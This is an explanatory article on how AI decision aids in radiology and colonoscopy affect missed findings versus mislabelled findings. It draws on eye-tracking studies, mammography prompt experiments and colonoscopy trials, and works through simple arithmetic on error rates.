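# Omission errors and misclassification errors in AI-assisted high-stakes decisions

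## What are the two kinds of error, and how can they be told apart?

AI decision aids are programs that help a person reach a judgement, usually by pointing out something that deserves attention or suggesting what it is. Radiologists use them to search scans for tumours, endoscopists to find polyps during a colonoscopy, and content moderators to find harmful posts among more than they could read. In most of these settings a person still makes the decision, and that person can either miss an important sign or notice it and label it wrongly. An aid designed to prevent one of these errors may do little to prevent the other. Much of what researchers know about telling them apart comes from radiology, because the images are kept on file and can be re-examined years later.

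*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reproduces a chest X-ray showing a cancer in the upper part of the left lung that the radiologist left out of the report. The radiologist may never have looked at that spot, or may have looked at it for several seconds and taken the shadow for an old scar. Either way, the report would be the same, and the hospital would count one false negative, which is a real target reported as absent. (A false positive is a target reported where there is none.) Brady classifies the case as "under-reading", a category for visible abnormalities that went unreported, which covers both possibilities. The remedies differ, though, because a mark on the image might have saved the patient if the radiologist had never looked there, but could at best have prompted second thoughts if the radiologist had already looked and decided.

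### Two meanings of "omission"

A missed cue is a failure of attention, in which the person never looked at the sign or looked without registering it. A misclassification is a failure of judgement about something the person did notice, such as calling a malignant lump benign. Both terms describe what happened in the person, whereas "omission" and "commission" describe what the aid did. "Omission" is confusing because two fields use it differently.

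*A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020) defines an omission in radiology as any false negative. Automation researchers, who took up the word in cockpit simulations, use it more narrowly for a failure to respond to a problem because the aid gave no alert. They call it a commission error when a person acts on an aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Both errors can result from automation bias, the tendency to use an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The missed lung cancer in Brady's X-ray is an omission in the radiologists' sense, but it would be one in the automation sense only if software had checked the film first and raised no alert.

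Omission and commission mean something different from a missed cue and a wrong label, as the four invented cases below show. The cancer goes unreported in all four.

| | Omission error: the aid gave no alert | Commission error: the aid gave wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cue | The software marks nothing. The radiologist skims the unmarked areas and never looks at the tumour. | The software labels a tumour benign. The radiologist accepts this without looking at the ragged edge that contradicts it. |
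| Misclassification | The software marks nothing. The radiologist sees the tumour, takes the missing mark as reassurance and calls it a cyst. | The software labels a tumour benign. The radiologist sees the ragged edge and calls the tumour benign anyway. |

So a commission error can produce a false negative, which surprises readers who expect "commission" to mean a false alarm.

The kind of error depends partly on the kind of aid. A detection aid (CADe, for computer-aided detection) marks possible findings with prompts, which are marks or alerts that show a person where to look. A classification aid (CADx, for computer-aided diagnosis) proposes what a finding is. Researchers use "reliance" for taking no action when an aid gives no alert and "compliance" for acting when it does. Both can be sensible, but omission errors come from reliance on an aid that has missed something, and many commission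 errors come from compliance with a wrong alert. The same software can also be used for triage, where its score determines which cases people examine, in what order and how closely. The score can therefore determine whether anyone has the chance to notice a sign at all.

### Sorting misses by where the eyes went

The standard way to tell the two failures apart is to record where a reader looks. In the 1970s the radiologist Harold Kundel, with Nodine and Carmody, tracked clinicians' eyes while they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the misses into three classes, which Wu and Wolfe (2019) describe in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it only briefly, with no sign that the reader noticed anything of interest. In a decision error, the reader looks at the target for a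 long time or keeps returning to it, but doesn't report it. Search and recognition errors are both missed cues, while decision errors are the closest eye-tracking equivalent of misclassification.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted missed nodules by how near the reader's gaze came and how long it stayed. A miss was a search error if the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if it stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

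The best evidence that gaze duration reveals something about judgement comes from comparing misses with other decisions. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked the eye movements of four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest images that contained 33 nodules. When the radiologists correctly passed over a clear area, they did so within one second about 80% of the time. When they reported a nodule, rightly or wrongly, nearly 80% of their gazes lasted longer than that. Gazes at missed nodules were more like those at reported ones. The radiologists had looked at every missed nodule, for 3.1 seconds on average, and in 65% of misses the gaze lasted more than a second. The missed nodules were also not significantly less conspicuous than the ones they found, on a measure combining size, contrast and edge sharpness. Manning and colleagues concluded that most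 of the misses were failures of interpretation. Four readers is a small sample, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people miss cancers mainly because they don't look.

The cut-off is the weak point, because sources set it at different gaze times. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, puts the time needed for recognition at 0.48 seconds. Wolfe used 0.5 seconds in a 2024 talk that the radiology news site AuntMinnie covered in *Image perception*. Manning and colleagues used one second, and studies of liver scans have used two. The longest cut-off is about four times the shortest, and any miss with a gaze time between them could be put in either class, depending on which cut-off is used.

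In *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection*, Mondal, Carter and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They pooled gaze recordings from 56 readers of the same 40 abdominal CT scans and took the 75 liver metastases (tumours spread from a cancer elsewhere) that at least one reader had missed. They merged Kundel's first two classes, counting a miss as a search error if the reader's gaze was on the metastasis for under two seconds and as a decision error if it was there for longer. They then labelled each metastasis by the kind of miss it mostly attracted, which gave 37 search and 38 decision. With a one-second cut-off, seven metastases changed label, giving 30 search and 45 decision. Depending on the cut-off, the same recordings therefore support the conclusion that about half of these tumours are mainly a search problem or that most are mainly a decision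 problem.

Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, object to any single cut-off for gaze time because different abnormalities take different lengths of time to recognise. A cut-off can misclassify errors in both directions. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that a reader can dismiss a metastasis as a cyst in well under two seconds. A two-second rule would count that wrong label as a failure to see. A reader can also stare at a spot and recognise nothing. Waite and colleagues give the example of a notch in the thigh bone near the knee, a sign of a torn ligament, which several radiologists missed even though they had unlimited time and knew that the film was abnormal. Nobody tracked their eyes, but they probably looked straight at it. A long gaze would put the miss among the decision errors, even though a reader who does not know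 that the notch means anything has not weighed it and chosen the wrong label.

Instead of measuring gaze time, researchers can ask people to say aloud where their attention is. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues did this with 20 observers reading 58 chest X-rays in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*. According to Adamo and colleagues, this method classified a smaller proportion of errors as decision errors than gaze time did, which suggests that some long gazes involve no conscious decision. But observers who described what they were doing made fewer of the errors under study, so the method itself affected the result. A person may also reject a shadow without mentioning it.

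The boundary between looking and not looking is also hard to draw. People take in something from the area around their point of gaze, and how much depends on the task. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which observers saw chest X-rays for only 300 milliseconds; detection fell by half when the nodule lay five degrees from the point of gaze. A researcher who draws a wider circle around each point of gaze will therefore count fewer search errors. The eye tracker adds further uncertainty, since the one in the liver studies was typically accurate to about 15 millimetres of anatomy, which is larger than many nodules. In pathology, readers move around a very large slide at changing magnification. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), a dataset of pathologists' gaze and navigation, includes a further class, the navigation error, for tumours that the reader never brought into view while zoomed in.

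Some cases are still clear. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung CT scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules failed to notice it. Their eyes rested on the gorilla for 329 milliseconds on average, which counts as a recognition error under every cut-off in use. That classification makes sense, because a radiologist who recognized a gorilla in a lung would not dismiss it as benign.

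The classes would also be more credible if they predicted how miss rates respond to a change in conditions, and Mondal and colleagues tested this. Ten other radiologists had read the same scans at normal and reduced radiation doses. A lower dose makes the image grainier. At the lower dose, the miss rate rose from 22% to 32% for search-prone metastases and from 7.6% to 10% for decision-prone ones, though the second rise could be due to chance. This is what one would expect if grain makes tumours harder to find but matters less once a radiologist has looked at them. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the direct test of whether dose affected the two groups differently was inconclusive, and the difference between the groups shrank further with the one-second cut-off.

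The ratio between the classes also varies with the type of image and the reader's habits. Decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, but they made up a relatively small proportion in a study of lung cancer screening with CT, which shows the chest as a stack of thin slices without overlapping structures. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. Some radiologists, known as drillers, keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the stack, while scanners look widely across each slice before moving on. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* puts the share of search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers.

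### The perceptual and cognitive split

Almost nobody tracks eyes outside the laboratory, and the figures usually quoted come from a different method. In the common version, given by Brady, 60 to 80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning the radiologist failed to identify the abnormality, and 20 to 40% are cognitive, meaning the radiologist identified it but misunderstood its significance. Waite and colleagues put the perceptual share at 42 to 80%, and Taylor at 48 to 80%.

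Reviewers produce these figures by comparing the old image with the old report once the diagnosis is known. If the abnormality is visible but the report does not mention it, they code the error as perceptual. If the report mentions it but draws the wrong conclusion, they code the error as cognitive. This method works for findings mentioned in the report. But a radiologist who sees a shadow and thinks it harmless may naturally leave it out. Reviewers cannot distinguish this from a shadow the radiologist never saw, so they code all such cases as perceptual.

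Many errors classed as perceptual may be decision errors. Waite and colleagues report that about 40% of omissions in eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays, bone films and mammograms were decision errors, and they say that the everyday use of "perceptual" is often incorrect. If that proportion held in ordinary practice, a perceptual share of 60 to 80% would fall to between 36 and 48%, and judgement would account for more than half of all errors. That is a large assumption, because laboratory readers know they are looking for nodules and are not interrupted by phone calls. Still, the usual figures cannot support the claim that most radiological errors are failures to see.

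The ranges differ for three other reasons, the first of which is where the cases come from. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, call Kim and Mansfield's classification the most recent and most used. It is based on 1,269 errors in 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses, all from problem case conferences at one US Army medical centre. Colleagues bring a case to such a conference because it was striking or did harm, so the collection is not a random sample of mistakes.

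The second is which errors count as perceptual. In Kim and Mansfield's data, 42% of errors were under-reading, 22% were "satisfaction of search", in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and misses a second, and 7% were abnormalities outside the area of interest. The perceptual share is 42% if only under-reading counts and 71% if all three do. Faulty reasoning, the largest plainly cognitive category, was 9%. Some of these names also imply a cause that nobody had observed. "Satisfaction of search" implies that the reader stopped looking, but in one eye-tracking study of such misses on chest X-rays, cited by Wu and Wolfe, very few were search errors and 58% were decision errors. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* uses another definition, close to the meaning of "missed cue", under which an error is perceptual if the reader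 either never examined the area or examined it without recognising the disease.

Hindsight is the third, because a reviewer who knows where the cancer turned up finds it easily on the older image. Brady cites a 1993 study in which other radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer. They saw evidence of cancer in 41% of the earlier images when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew the later findings. Much of what a reviewer codes as "visible but missed" was therefore visible mainly to someone who already knew the later findings. Brady prefers "discrepancy" for many such cases and keeps "error" for those where the radiologist should have been able to get it right.

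### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

All of these classes describe misses, and a reader could avoid every miss by calling every case cancer. Judging a reader therefore requires two more numbers, which account for both misses and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the reader correctly reports. Specificity is the share of target-free cases that the reader correctly clears. The number of people affected by each kind of error also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target. For example, at a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 screening scans include ten cancers. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds eight of the ten and raises a false alarm on 99 of the 990 healthy people.

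After noticing a feature, a person calls the case positive only if their suspicion exceeds a threshold. Manning and colleagues describe the decision as depending on both how abnormal the feature appears to the observer and where the observer draws the line of normality. A reader with a higher threshold mislabels more cancers as benign and fewer harmless spots as cancer than a reader with a lower one, even if both see the same things. An aid also has a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert, and raising that threshold likewise leads to more misses and fewer false alarms.

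For this reason, a change in sensitivity does not show that anyone's perception changed. Adamo and colleagues describe two patterns in chest X-ray studies where the presence of one abnormality made readers miss another. In the older studies, which used film, readers found fewer targets but raised as many false alarms as before, so they had become worse at telling targets from everything else. In later studies, which used digital images, readers both found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms, because they had become more reluctant to report anything. Someone who looked only at the misses could not tell these patterns apart. Readers with similar sensitivity can also differ in skill. Mondal and colleagues mention an earlier study of 25 radiologists, using the same liver scans, in which abdominal specialists found about as many metastases as trainees did but were better at telling metastases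 from other things.

### What happens to misses when an aid improves one stage

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the two failures combine. Let *a* be the chance that a person notices a target, and *c* the chance that the person labels it correctly once noticed. A miss happens if the person does not notice the target, or notices it and gets it wrong:

P(miss) = (1 − a) + a(1 − c)

The first term represents missed cues and the second represents misclassifications. The second term is multiplied by *a* because only a target that somebody has noticed can be mislabeled.

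Suppose a reader notices 80% of tumours and correctly labels 90% of those (the numbers are invented). Of 100 tumours, the reader overlooks 20 and mislabels 8, so 28 go unreported. Now a detection aid raises the share noticed to 95% and changes nothing else. The reader overlooks 5 and mislabels 9.5, which nearly halves the unreported total to 14.5. Wrong labels increase because the reader notices more tumours and so has more to label. Their share of the unreported tumours rises from under a third to about two thirds. A department that reviewed its missed cancers a year later might wrongly conclude that its radiologists' judgement had got worse.

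These terms roughly describe real readers. In an eye-tracking study of lung CT that the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reported, one radiologist's gaze passed close to 100 of 157 nodules, and the radiologist accepted 47 of those. That gives an *a* of 0.64 and a *c* of 0.47. The radiologist missed 70% of the nodules, about half because the gaze never came near them and half because the radiologist did not accept them. At the other end of the range, a radiologist covered 124 and accepted 103, and so missed 34%, mostly nodules the gaze had never come near. The fit is loose because a radiologist's gaze can pass over a nodule without the radiologist noticing it. Such a nodule lowers *c* here, though it should count as a missed cue.

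In *Targeted training reduces search errors but not classification errors*, Hsieh, Inoue and colleagues (2024) trained 31 radiologists to search liver scans more thoroughly, using feedback from an eye tracker, and separately trained them to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. The share of metastases missed through search errors fell from 11% to 8%, while classification errors did not change. Under the formula, wrong labels should rise slightly when radiologists notice more metastases, but the gain in noticing was so small that this rise would be far too small to detect. Overall accuracy, on a score that also penalizes false marks, did not improve. The study had no control group, and the radiologists read the same 40 scans before and after training, so some of the gain in search may come from remembering the scans.

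The invented example assumed that the reader labels the tumours noticed only with the aid as accurately as those noticed without it. That may be wrong. If a tumour was missed because it was small and faint, it is probably also harder to label. The next table keeps the reader's accuracy at 90% for the 80 tumours noticed without the aid and varies it for the 15 noticed only with it.

| Of 100 tumours | Overlooked | Mislabelled | Total missed | Wrong labels as a share of misses |
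|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| Aid; reader labels 90% of the new ones correctly | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 66% |
| Aid; reader labels half of the new ones correctly | 5 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 76% |
| Aid; reader labels none of the new ones correctly | 5 | 23 | 28 | 82% |

The gain from a detection aid is the number of newly noticed targets times the chance of labelling those targets correctly. The reader's average accuracy on everything else does not affect this gain. In the bottom row, the aid works as intended, but no patient benefits.

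Which row is realistic depends on why people overlooked the targets, and the evidence on that is mixed. Some overlooked findings are obvious once somebody looks. Taylor shows an X-ray of a premature infant, taken to check the position of a feeding tube, in which the radiologist missed a healing fracture of the upper arm at the edge of the picture. A prompt on that fracture would probably have been enough. In the experiment by Manning and colleagues, however, the radiologists had already looked at every missed lung nodule, so a prompt would have sent them back to something they had failed to recognise or had rejected. The formula also leaves out false alarms. An aid that marks more tumours will usually mark more harmless spots as well, and a reader who learns that most marks are false alarms may start to dismiss the correct ones too, which lowers *c* for the targets the aid was meant to help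 them catch.

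## Does AI help more with finding things or with naming them?

Experiments with letters show how much it helps to mark possible targets when nobody could mislabel the real one. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) asked 20 psychology students to look for a T among Ls. Each display held 24 letters in various shades of grey, some barely visible, on a cloudy background that imitated the texture of a mammogram. Half of the displays contained a T. The students saw every display twice, mixed in among hundreds of others, once with a yellow box around every letter and once without. The boxes showed where the letters were but not which one was the T, like a detection aid that never overlooks anything but also marks every harmless spot.

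### Random and repeatable misses

Showing each display twice let the researchers separate random misses from repeatable ones. A random miss is a lapse, and the same student would probably find the same T at another attempt. A repeatable miss happens every time that student searches that display. Let P1 be the share of Ts that a student misses at the first showing, P2 the share missed at the second, and P12 the share missed both times. If all misses are random, missing a T once does not make the student any more likely to miss it again, and the chances multiply:

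P12 = P1 × P2

If all misses are repeatable, P12 equals the smaller of P1 and P2. A student who misses 10% of the Ts at each showing would therefore miss 1% of them twice if the misses were random, and 10% if they were repeatable. Real results usually fall in between. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, who describe the test in full, also give a formula for *d*, the share of displays whose T a given student will never find:

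d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

If the student in the example misses 4% of the Ts both times, *d* is about 3.6%, so a little over a third of the misses at each showing are repeatable.

With white letters on plain grey, almost all misses were random. With the cloudy background, some were random and some repeatable, and faint Ts accounted for more of the repeatable ones. The researchers then tested three aids. Boxes around the letters reduced misses, mainly the repeatable ones. A yellow dot that jumped to random places made no difference, and neither did an outlined square that moved across the display in a spiral. Moving people's attention around the display apparently wasn't enough if the aid didn't show where the letters were.

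In the 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues added an eye tracker to find out why the boxes helped. The boxes reduced misses only for Ts at the faintest of four contrast levels. Without boxes, students who missed a faint T had usually not looked close to it. With boxes, their gaze came about as close to the Ts they missed as to the ones they found. The boxes had removed many of the search errors, and most of the remaining misses of faint Ts were recognition errors. Students' eyes also paused more briefly when there were boxes, so the boxes may have made letters slightly easier to process, but Li and colleagues think they helped mostly by guiding the eyes better. A second experiment with 20 more students gave the same result for faint Ts, but in it the boxes also slowed the search for clearer Ts without reducing misses of them.

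Pointing did not eliminate failures to recognise what was there, even under these favourable conditions. A T is unmistakable once someone has registered it, and half of the displays contained one, whereas *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that cancers make up under 1% of cases in breast screening.

### Correct prompts that radiologists rejected

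Recognising a cancer on a mammogram is much harder than recognising the letter T. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested how well eight radiologists used prompts from software of the early 2000s. The radiologists read 300 film examinations, first without the software and then with it. In 66 of the examinations, a radiologist had missed a cancer in ordinary practice. The other 234 were from women who had remained free of cancer for at least two years.

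With the prompts, sensitivity rose by 9.9% and the rate at which radiologists recalled women for further tests rose by 12.1%, both in relative terms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, which covered an early presentation of the results, gives sensitivity as 58% without prompts and 64% with them. The radiologists would have recalled 76 of the healthy women without prompts and 85 with them. A lower threshold for recall would produce much the same pattern. A combined score for correct and false marks improved from 0.641 to 0.659, but that could be due to chance.

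The radiologists ignored 71% of the correct prompts. Acting on the other 29% raised sensitivity by six percentage points. If the 71% covers only cancers they had missed on their own, as the corrected abstract suggests, acting on every correct prompt would have raised sensitivity by about 21 points, to 79%. When radiologists rejected a correct prompt, they had usually dismissed the finding as benign, so a possible missed cue became a misclassification. They were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt if the software had marked the cancer on only one of the two X-ray views that showed it. They had some reason to be sceptical, since the software also marked about 600 harmless spots, and they correctly ignored most of those.

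Every cancer in the experiment was one that somebody had already missed, so the 71% does not describe ordinary screening. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues examined 201 cancers from CADET II, a British screening trial in which one radiologist read each case with software prompts. According to AuntMinnie, the radiologists recalled 160 of these women and ignored a correct prompt in 16 of the other 41. They ignored correct prompts on 12 of 31 subtle cancers, a much higher rate than for obvious ones.

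Newer software for chest X-rays did better. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software*, readers missed 117 abnormalities on their own and accepted the software's finding for 78 of them, or 67%. They accepted it more often for distinct abnormalities (74%) than for obscure ones (55%).

If the difficulty lies in judging a suspicious spot, help with judgement should improve readings more than prompts do. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, tested this by presenting the same software's output in two ways. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammography studies twice. In one reading, they recorded their findings and then saw the software's prompts. In the other, the software showed a score for how suspicious a spot was only when a reader queried it. The researchers measured how well readers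 located cancers at the low false-alarm rates typical of screening. Performance was 0.57 without help, and prompts did not change it. With scores on request, it was 0.62.

Both readings used the same software, so the software can't explain the difference. Readers saw scores only for spots they queried, so the improvement must have come mostly from better judgement of spots they had already noticed. They may also have done better because asking for help only when they wanted it spared them many false prompts. Nico Karssemeijer, who worked on the system, had argued for this approach in 2008. He said in AuntMinnieEurope's *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection* that misinterpretation is a much more common cause of missed breast cancer in screening than oversight.

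### Finding polyps

Mammography therefore suggests that AI helps more with naming than with finding, but colonoscopy suggests the opposite. Colonoscopy also allows a closer comparison because it includes both tasks. An endoscopist pushes a camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Polyps called adenomas can turn into cancer, whereas hyperplastic polyps are usually harmless. Detection aids draw boxes around suspected polyps on the live video, and classification aids label them by type. The endoscopist normally removes the polyp and sends it to a pathologist, and researchers can use the pathologist's diagnosis to judge both kinds of aid.

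The usual measure of finding is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* (2023) reports that Cesare Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 44.0% of patients with a detection aid and in 35.9% without one. The aid also reduced the miss rate by 55%. But with the aid, they also removed more polyps with no potential for cancer, 0.52 per colonoscopy instead of 0.34, or about one more for every five or six patients.

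The fall in misses looks much larger than the rise in detection because the miss rate counts adenomas, while the detection rate counts patients in whom at least one adenoma is found. Researchers measure misses in tandem trials, in which each patient has two colonoscopies in a row and any adenoma found only in the second counts as missed. If an endoscopist has found one of a patient's three adenomas, finding the other two lowers the miss rate but does not change the detection rate. A later analysis of 44 trials, which *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises, gives similar results. Detection rose from 36.7% to 44.7%, and the miss rate fell from 35.3% to 16.1%.

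Prompts probably work better here than in mammography because an endoscopist who sees a box can move the camera closer, wash the spot and remove the polyp within minutes. A pathologist identifies the polyp afterwards, so the endoscopist can act on a correct prompt without being sure what the polyp is. A radiologist who accepts a prompt has to call a woman back for more tests, so they need to be more confident that the finding is real.

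*Clinical consequences of computer-aided colorectal polyp detection* used a different study design and reports a much smaller benefit. Endoscopists examined 946 patients without seeing the software's boxes, while a second observer followed the examination with the boxes visible. If the software marked something the endoscopist had passed over, the endoscopist looked again. Of the 2,141 polyps found in total, the endoscopists found 96.0% unaided and the software marked 94.6%, although the software did better on adenomas alone. The second looks added 86 polyps, nearly three-quarters of them smaller than 5 mm, and raised the adenoma detection rate by only 1.1%. They changed the recommended date of the next colonoscopy for 22 patients, and procedures took 43% longer.

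This design isolates the endoscopist's chance of noticing a polyp, because the endoscopist and the software worked from the same video. In a randomised trial, endoscopists know when they are using the aid and may search differently, which could account for some of the difference between groups. However, the unaided endoscopists in the 946-patient study may have been unusually careful because an observer was watching them in real time.

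Two randomised trials published in 2026 found no significant benefit from AI assistance in colonoscopy. The CADLY2 trial involved 733 patients at nine specialist centres with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. The detection rate was 34% with the aid and 31% without it, according to *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, on the American Gastroenterological Association's news site. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 34.5% with the aid and 32.9% without it among 914 patients at five German practices. Poor software probably doesn't explain the German result, since only 2.2% of the software's detections were false and it had matched commercial systems in earlier testing, according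 to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*.

Neither trial shows that the aids have no effect. In the German trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 4.5 percentage points to a gain of 7.7, and that upper limit is almost as large as the average gain in the 21 pooled trials. Lux and colleagues had planned for an improvement of nine points, and they estimate that confirming the small difference they saw would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

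### Naming polyps

If classification aids helped endoscopists reliably identify the types of tiny polyps on screen, endoscopists could leave harmless ones in place and discard others without sending them to a laboratory. This could avoid many removals and laboratory tests, because endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one case of bowel cancer, according to Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*.

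CADLY2 also examined this task. The software correctly labelled 86% of neoplastic polyps, those that can progress to cancer, while expert endoscopists correctly labelled 90%. Both correctly labelled slightly more than 90% of the others. These figures count sessile serrated lesions as non-neoplastic, although these flat polyps can also become cancerous. When the researchers counted them as neoplastic, both the software and the endoscopists correctly labelled a smaller share of neoplastic polyps. This part of the trial compared software with experts, so it can't show whether endoscopists label polyps more accurately with the software than without it.

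*Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026) compared endoscopists at a Montreal hospital with and without software that labels polyps. The study collected 1,827 polyps of 5 mm or less, which 30 endoscopists had labelled during routine colonoscopies. The endoscopists recognised 85.6% of adenomas with the software and 83.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software alone recognised only 76.1%, so endoscopists who saw its labels must have overruled many of its mistakes.

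*Human-machine interaction in optical polyp diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when endoscopists accept a label. The study comes from the same hospital and may include some of the same patients. The software labelled 754 polyps smaller than 10 mm as either neoplastic or hyperplastic, and the endoscopist accepted the label or gave another diagnosis. Pathology later showed that 31.3% of the accepted "hyperplastic" labels were wrong, compared with 10.9% of the accepted "neoplastic" labels. The "hyperplastic" mistakes are more dangerous if endoscopists use the label to decide which polyps to leave in the bowel.

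Prevalence alone could produce a similar gap between these percentages, so the gap doesn't show that endoscopists checked "hyperplastic" labels less carefully. If 65 of 100 polyps were neoplastic and the software labeled 80% of each kind correctly (invented numbers), it would call 59 polyps neoplastic, 7 of them wrongly (12%), and 41 hyperplastic, 13 of them wrongly (32%). Someone who accepted every label would show nearly the same imbalance as the Montreal endoscopists.

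Rejecting a label also led to errors. Endoscopists wrongly called the polyp a sessile serrated lesion in 29.5% of cases where they rejected a correct "hyperplastic" label and in 23.4% of cases where they rejected a correct "neoplastic" label. The software had no separate category for these lesions, so the endoscopists had to recognise them without its help.

Lagström and colleagues found the opposite weakness at four Danish centres. Among 184 tiny polyps in the lower colon and rectum, the software they tested correctly identified 93% of the adenomas (sensitivity) but only 33% of the harmless polyps (specificity). An endoscopist who trusted it would leave few adenomas behind but would remove many harmless polyps unnecessarily. The European guideline for leaving such polyps in place sets thresholds of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Across the whole colon, the software also gave no prediction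 for 83 of 772 polyps. An earlier study of software from the same product line had reported 93% specificity, so it is hard to give a single accuracy figure even for one brand.

Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI aids for both detecting and classifying polyps in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, written for the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. They included 43 studies of detection, and average detection rates rose with every system they analysed, though not significantly for two of them. They found only nine eligible studies of classification. Some showed improved sensitivity, others showed the opposite or no clear difference, and several did not compare results with those of an unaided endoscopist. Downes and colleagues thought that no strong conclusion was possible.

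### Polyps that the camera never showed

Neither kind of aid can help with a polyp that never appears on the screen, because the software analyses only the video. A polyp can sit behind a fold of the colon or under a film of stool while the camera passes. In *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia* (2026), Kader, Hassan and colleagues attribute missed polyps mainly to inadequate views of the lining and to failure to recognise visible polyps. A detection aid addresses only the failure to recognise them.

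The formula for misses in the previous section assumed that the target was there to see. For colonoscopy it needs another term, *v*, the chance that the camera shows the polyp clearly. With *a* as the chance of noticing a visible polyp and *c* as the chance of labelling it correctly after that:

P(found and correctly named) = v × a × c

Suppose the camera shows 85 of 100 adenomas and the endoscopist notices 90% of those, or 76 to 77 (again, the numbers are invented). Even a perfect detection aid could raise that only to 85. An endoscopist who worked the camera more carefully and brought 95 adenomas into view would find 85 or 86 without any aid. Robert Hüneburg, who led CADLY2, makes the practical version of this argument in AGA's report, calling careful exposure of the lining, enough time and a clean bowel the foundations of effective surveillance.

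It is unclear how much of the problem lies in *v*. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) gives an average adenoma miss rate of about 26% in tandem studies. In the 946-patient study, where endoscopist and software shared one view, second looks added only 4% to the total number of polyps. The gap could mean that most missed adenomas never came into view. But the pooled tandem trials suggest otherwise, since an aid could hardly halve the miss rate unless at least half of the missed adenomas had been visible. Another tandem trial, *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, found no reduction among expert endoscopists, whose miss rate was 21.3% with the aid and 18.1% without. The proportion of missed polyps that were hidden rather than overlooked probably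 varies a great deal between endoscopists.

### Baseline skill, polyp size and unequal comparisons

The colonoscopy evidence suggests that AI helps more with finding than with naming, but the benefit may depend on the endoscopist. Researchers often attribute the lack of benefit in some trials to the endoscopists' skill. The ten doctors in the German trial had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, and those in CADLY2 worked at expert centres and took about 15 minutes to withdraw the camera. Doctors who already find nearly everything have little to gain from a prompt. However, the detection rates don't fit this explanation very well.

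| Evidence | Endoscopists | Adenoma detection without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pooled trials (HealthDay) | Varied | 35.9% | 44.0% |
| EAGLE trial (Kader and colleagues) | 22, at eight European centres | 35.9% | 43.2% |
| German practices (Lux and colleagues) | Ten, very experienced | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| CADLY2 (AGA) | Experts in Lynch syndrome | 31% | 34% |

The two trials without a significant benefit started from lower detection rates than the others. The lower rates don't show that the experts were less skilled, because a detection rate also depends on how many patients have an adenoma, and half of the patients in CADLY2 were about 50 or younger.

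Comparisons within a trial avoid that problem but are small. Four of the German endoscopists had unaided detection rates below 25%. They improved by 5.9 percentage points with the aid, while the better detectors improved by 0.9. The confidence interval for the weaker group ran from a loss of 7.9 points to a gain of 19.3. Altal and colleagues pooled five trials with 3,158 patients whose endoscopists were trainees or relatively inexperienced. The aid increased the share of patients with a detected adenoma by a relative 17%, no larger than the 21 to 24% in the pooled trials of endoscopists in general. If inexperience were the main reason the aid helped, trainees should have gained more.

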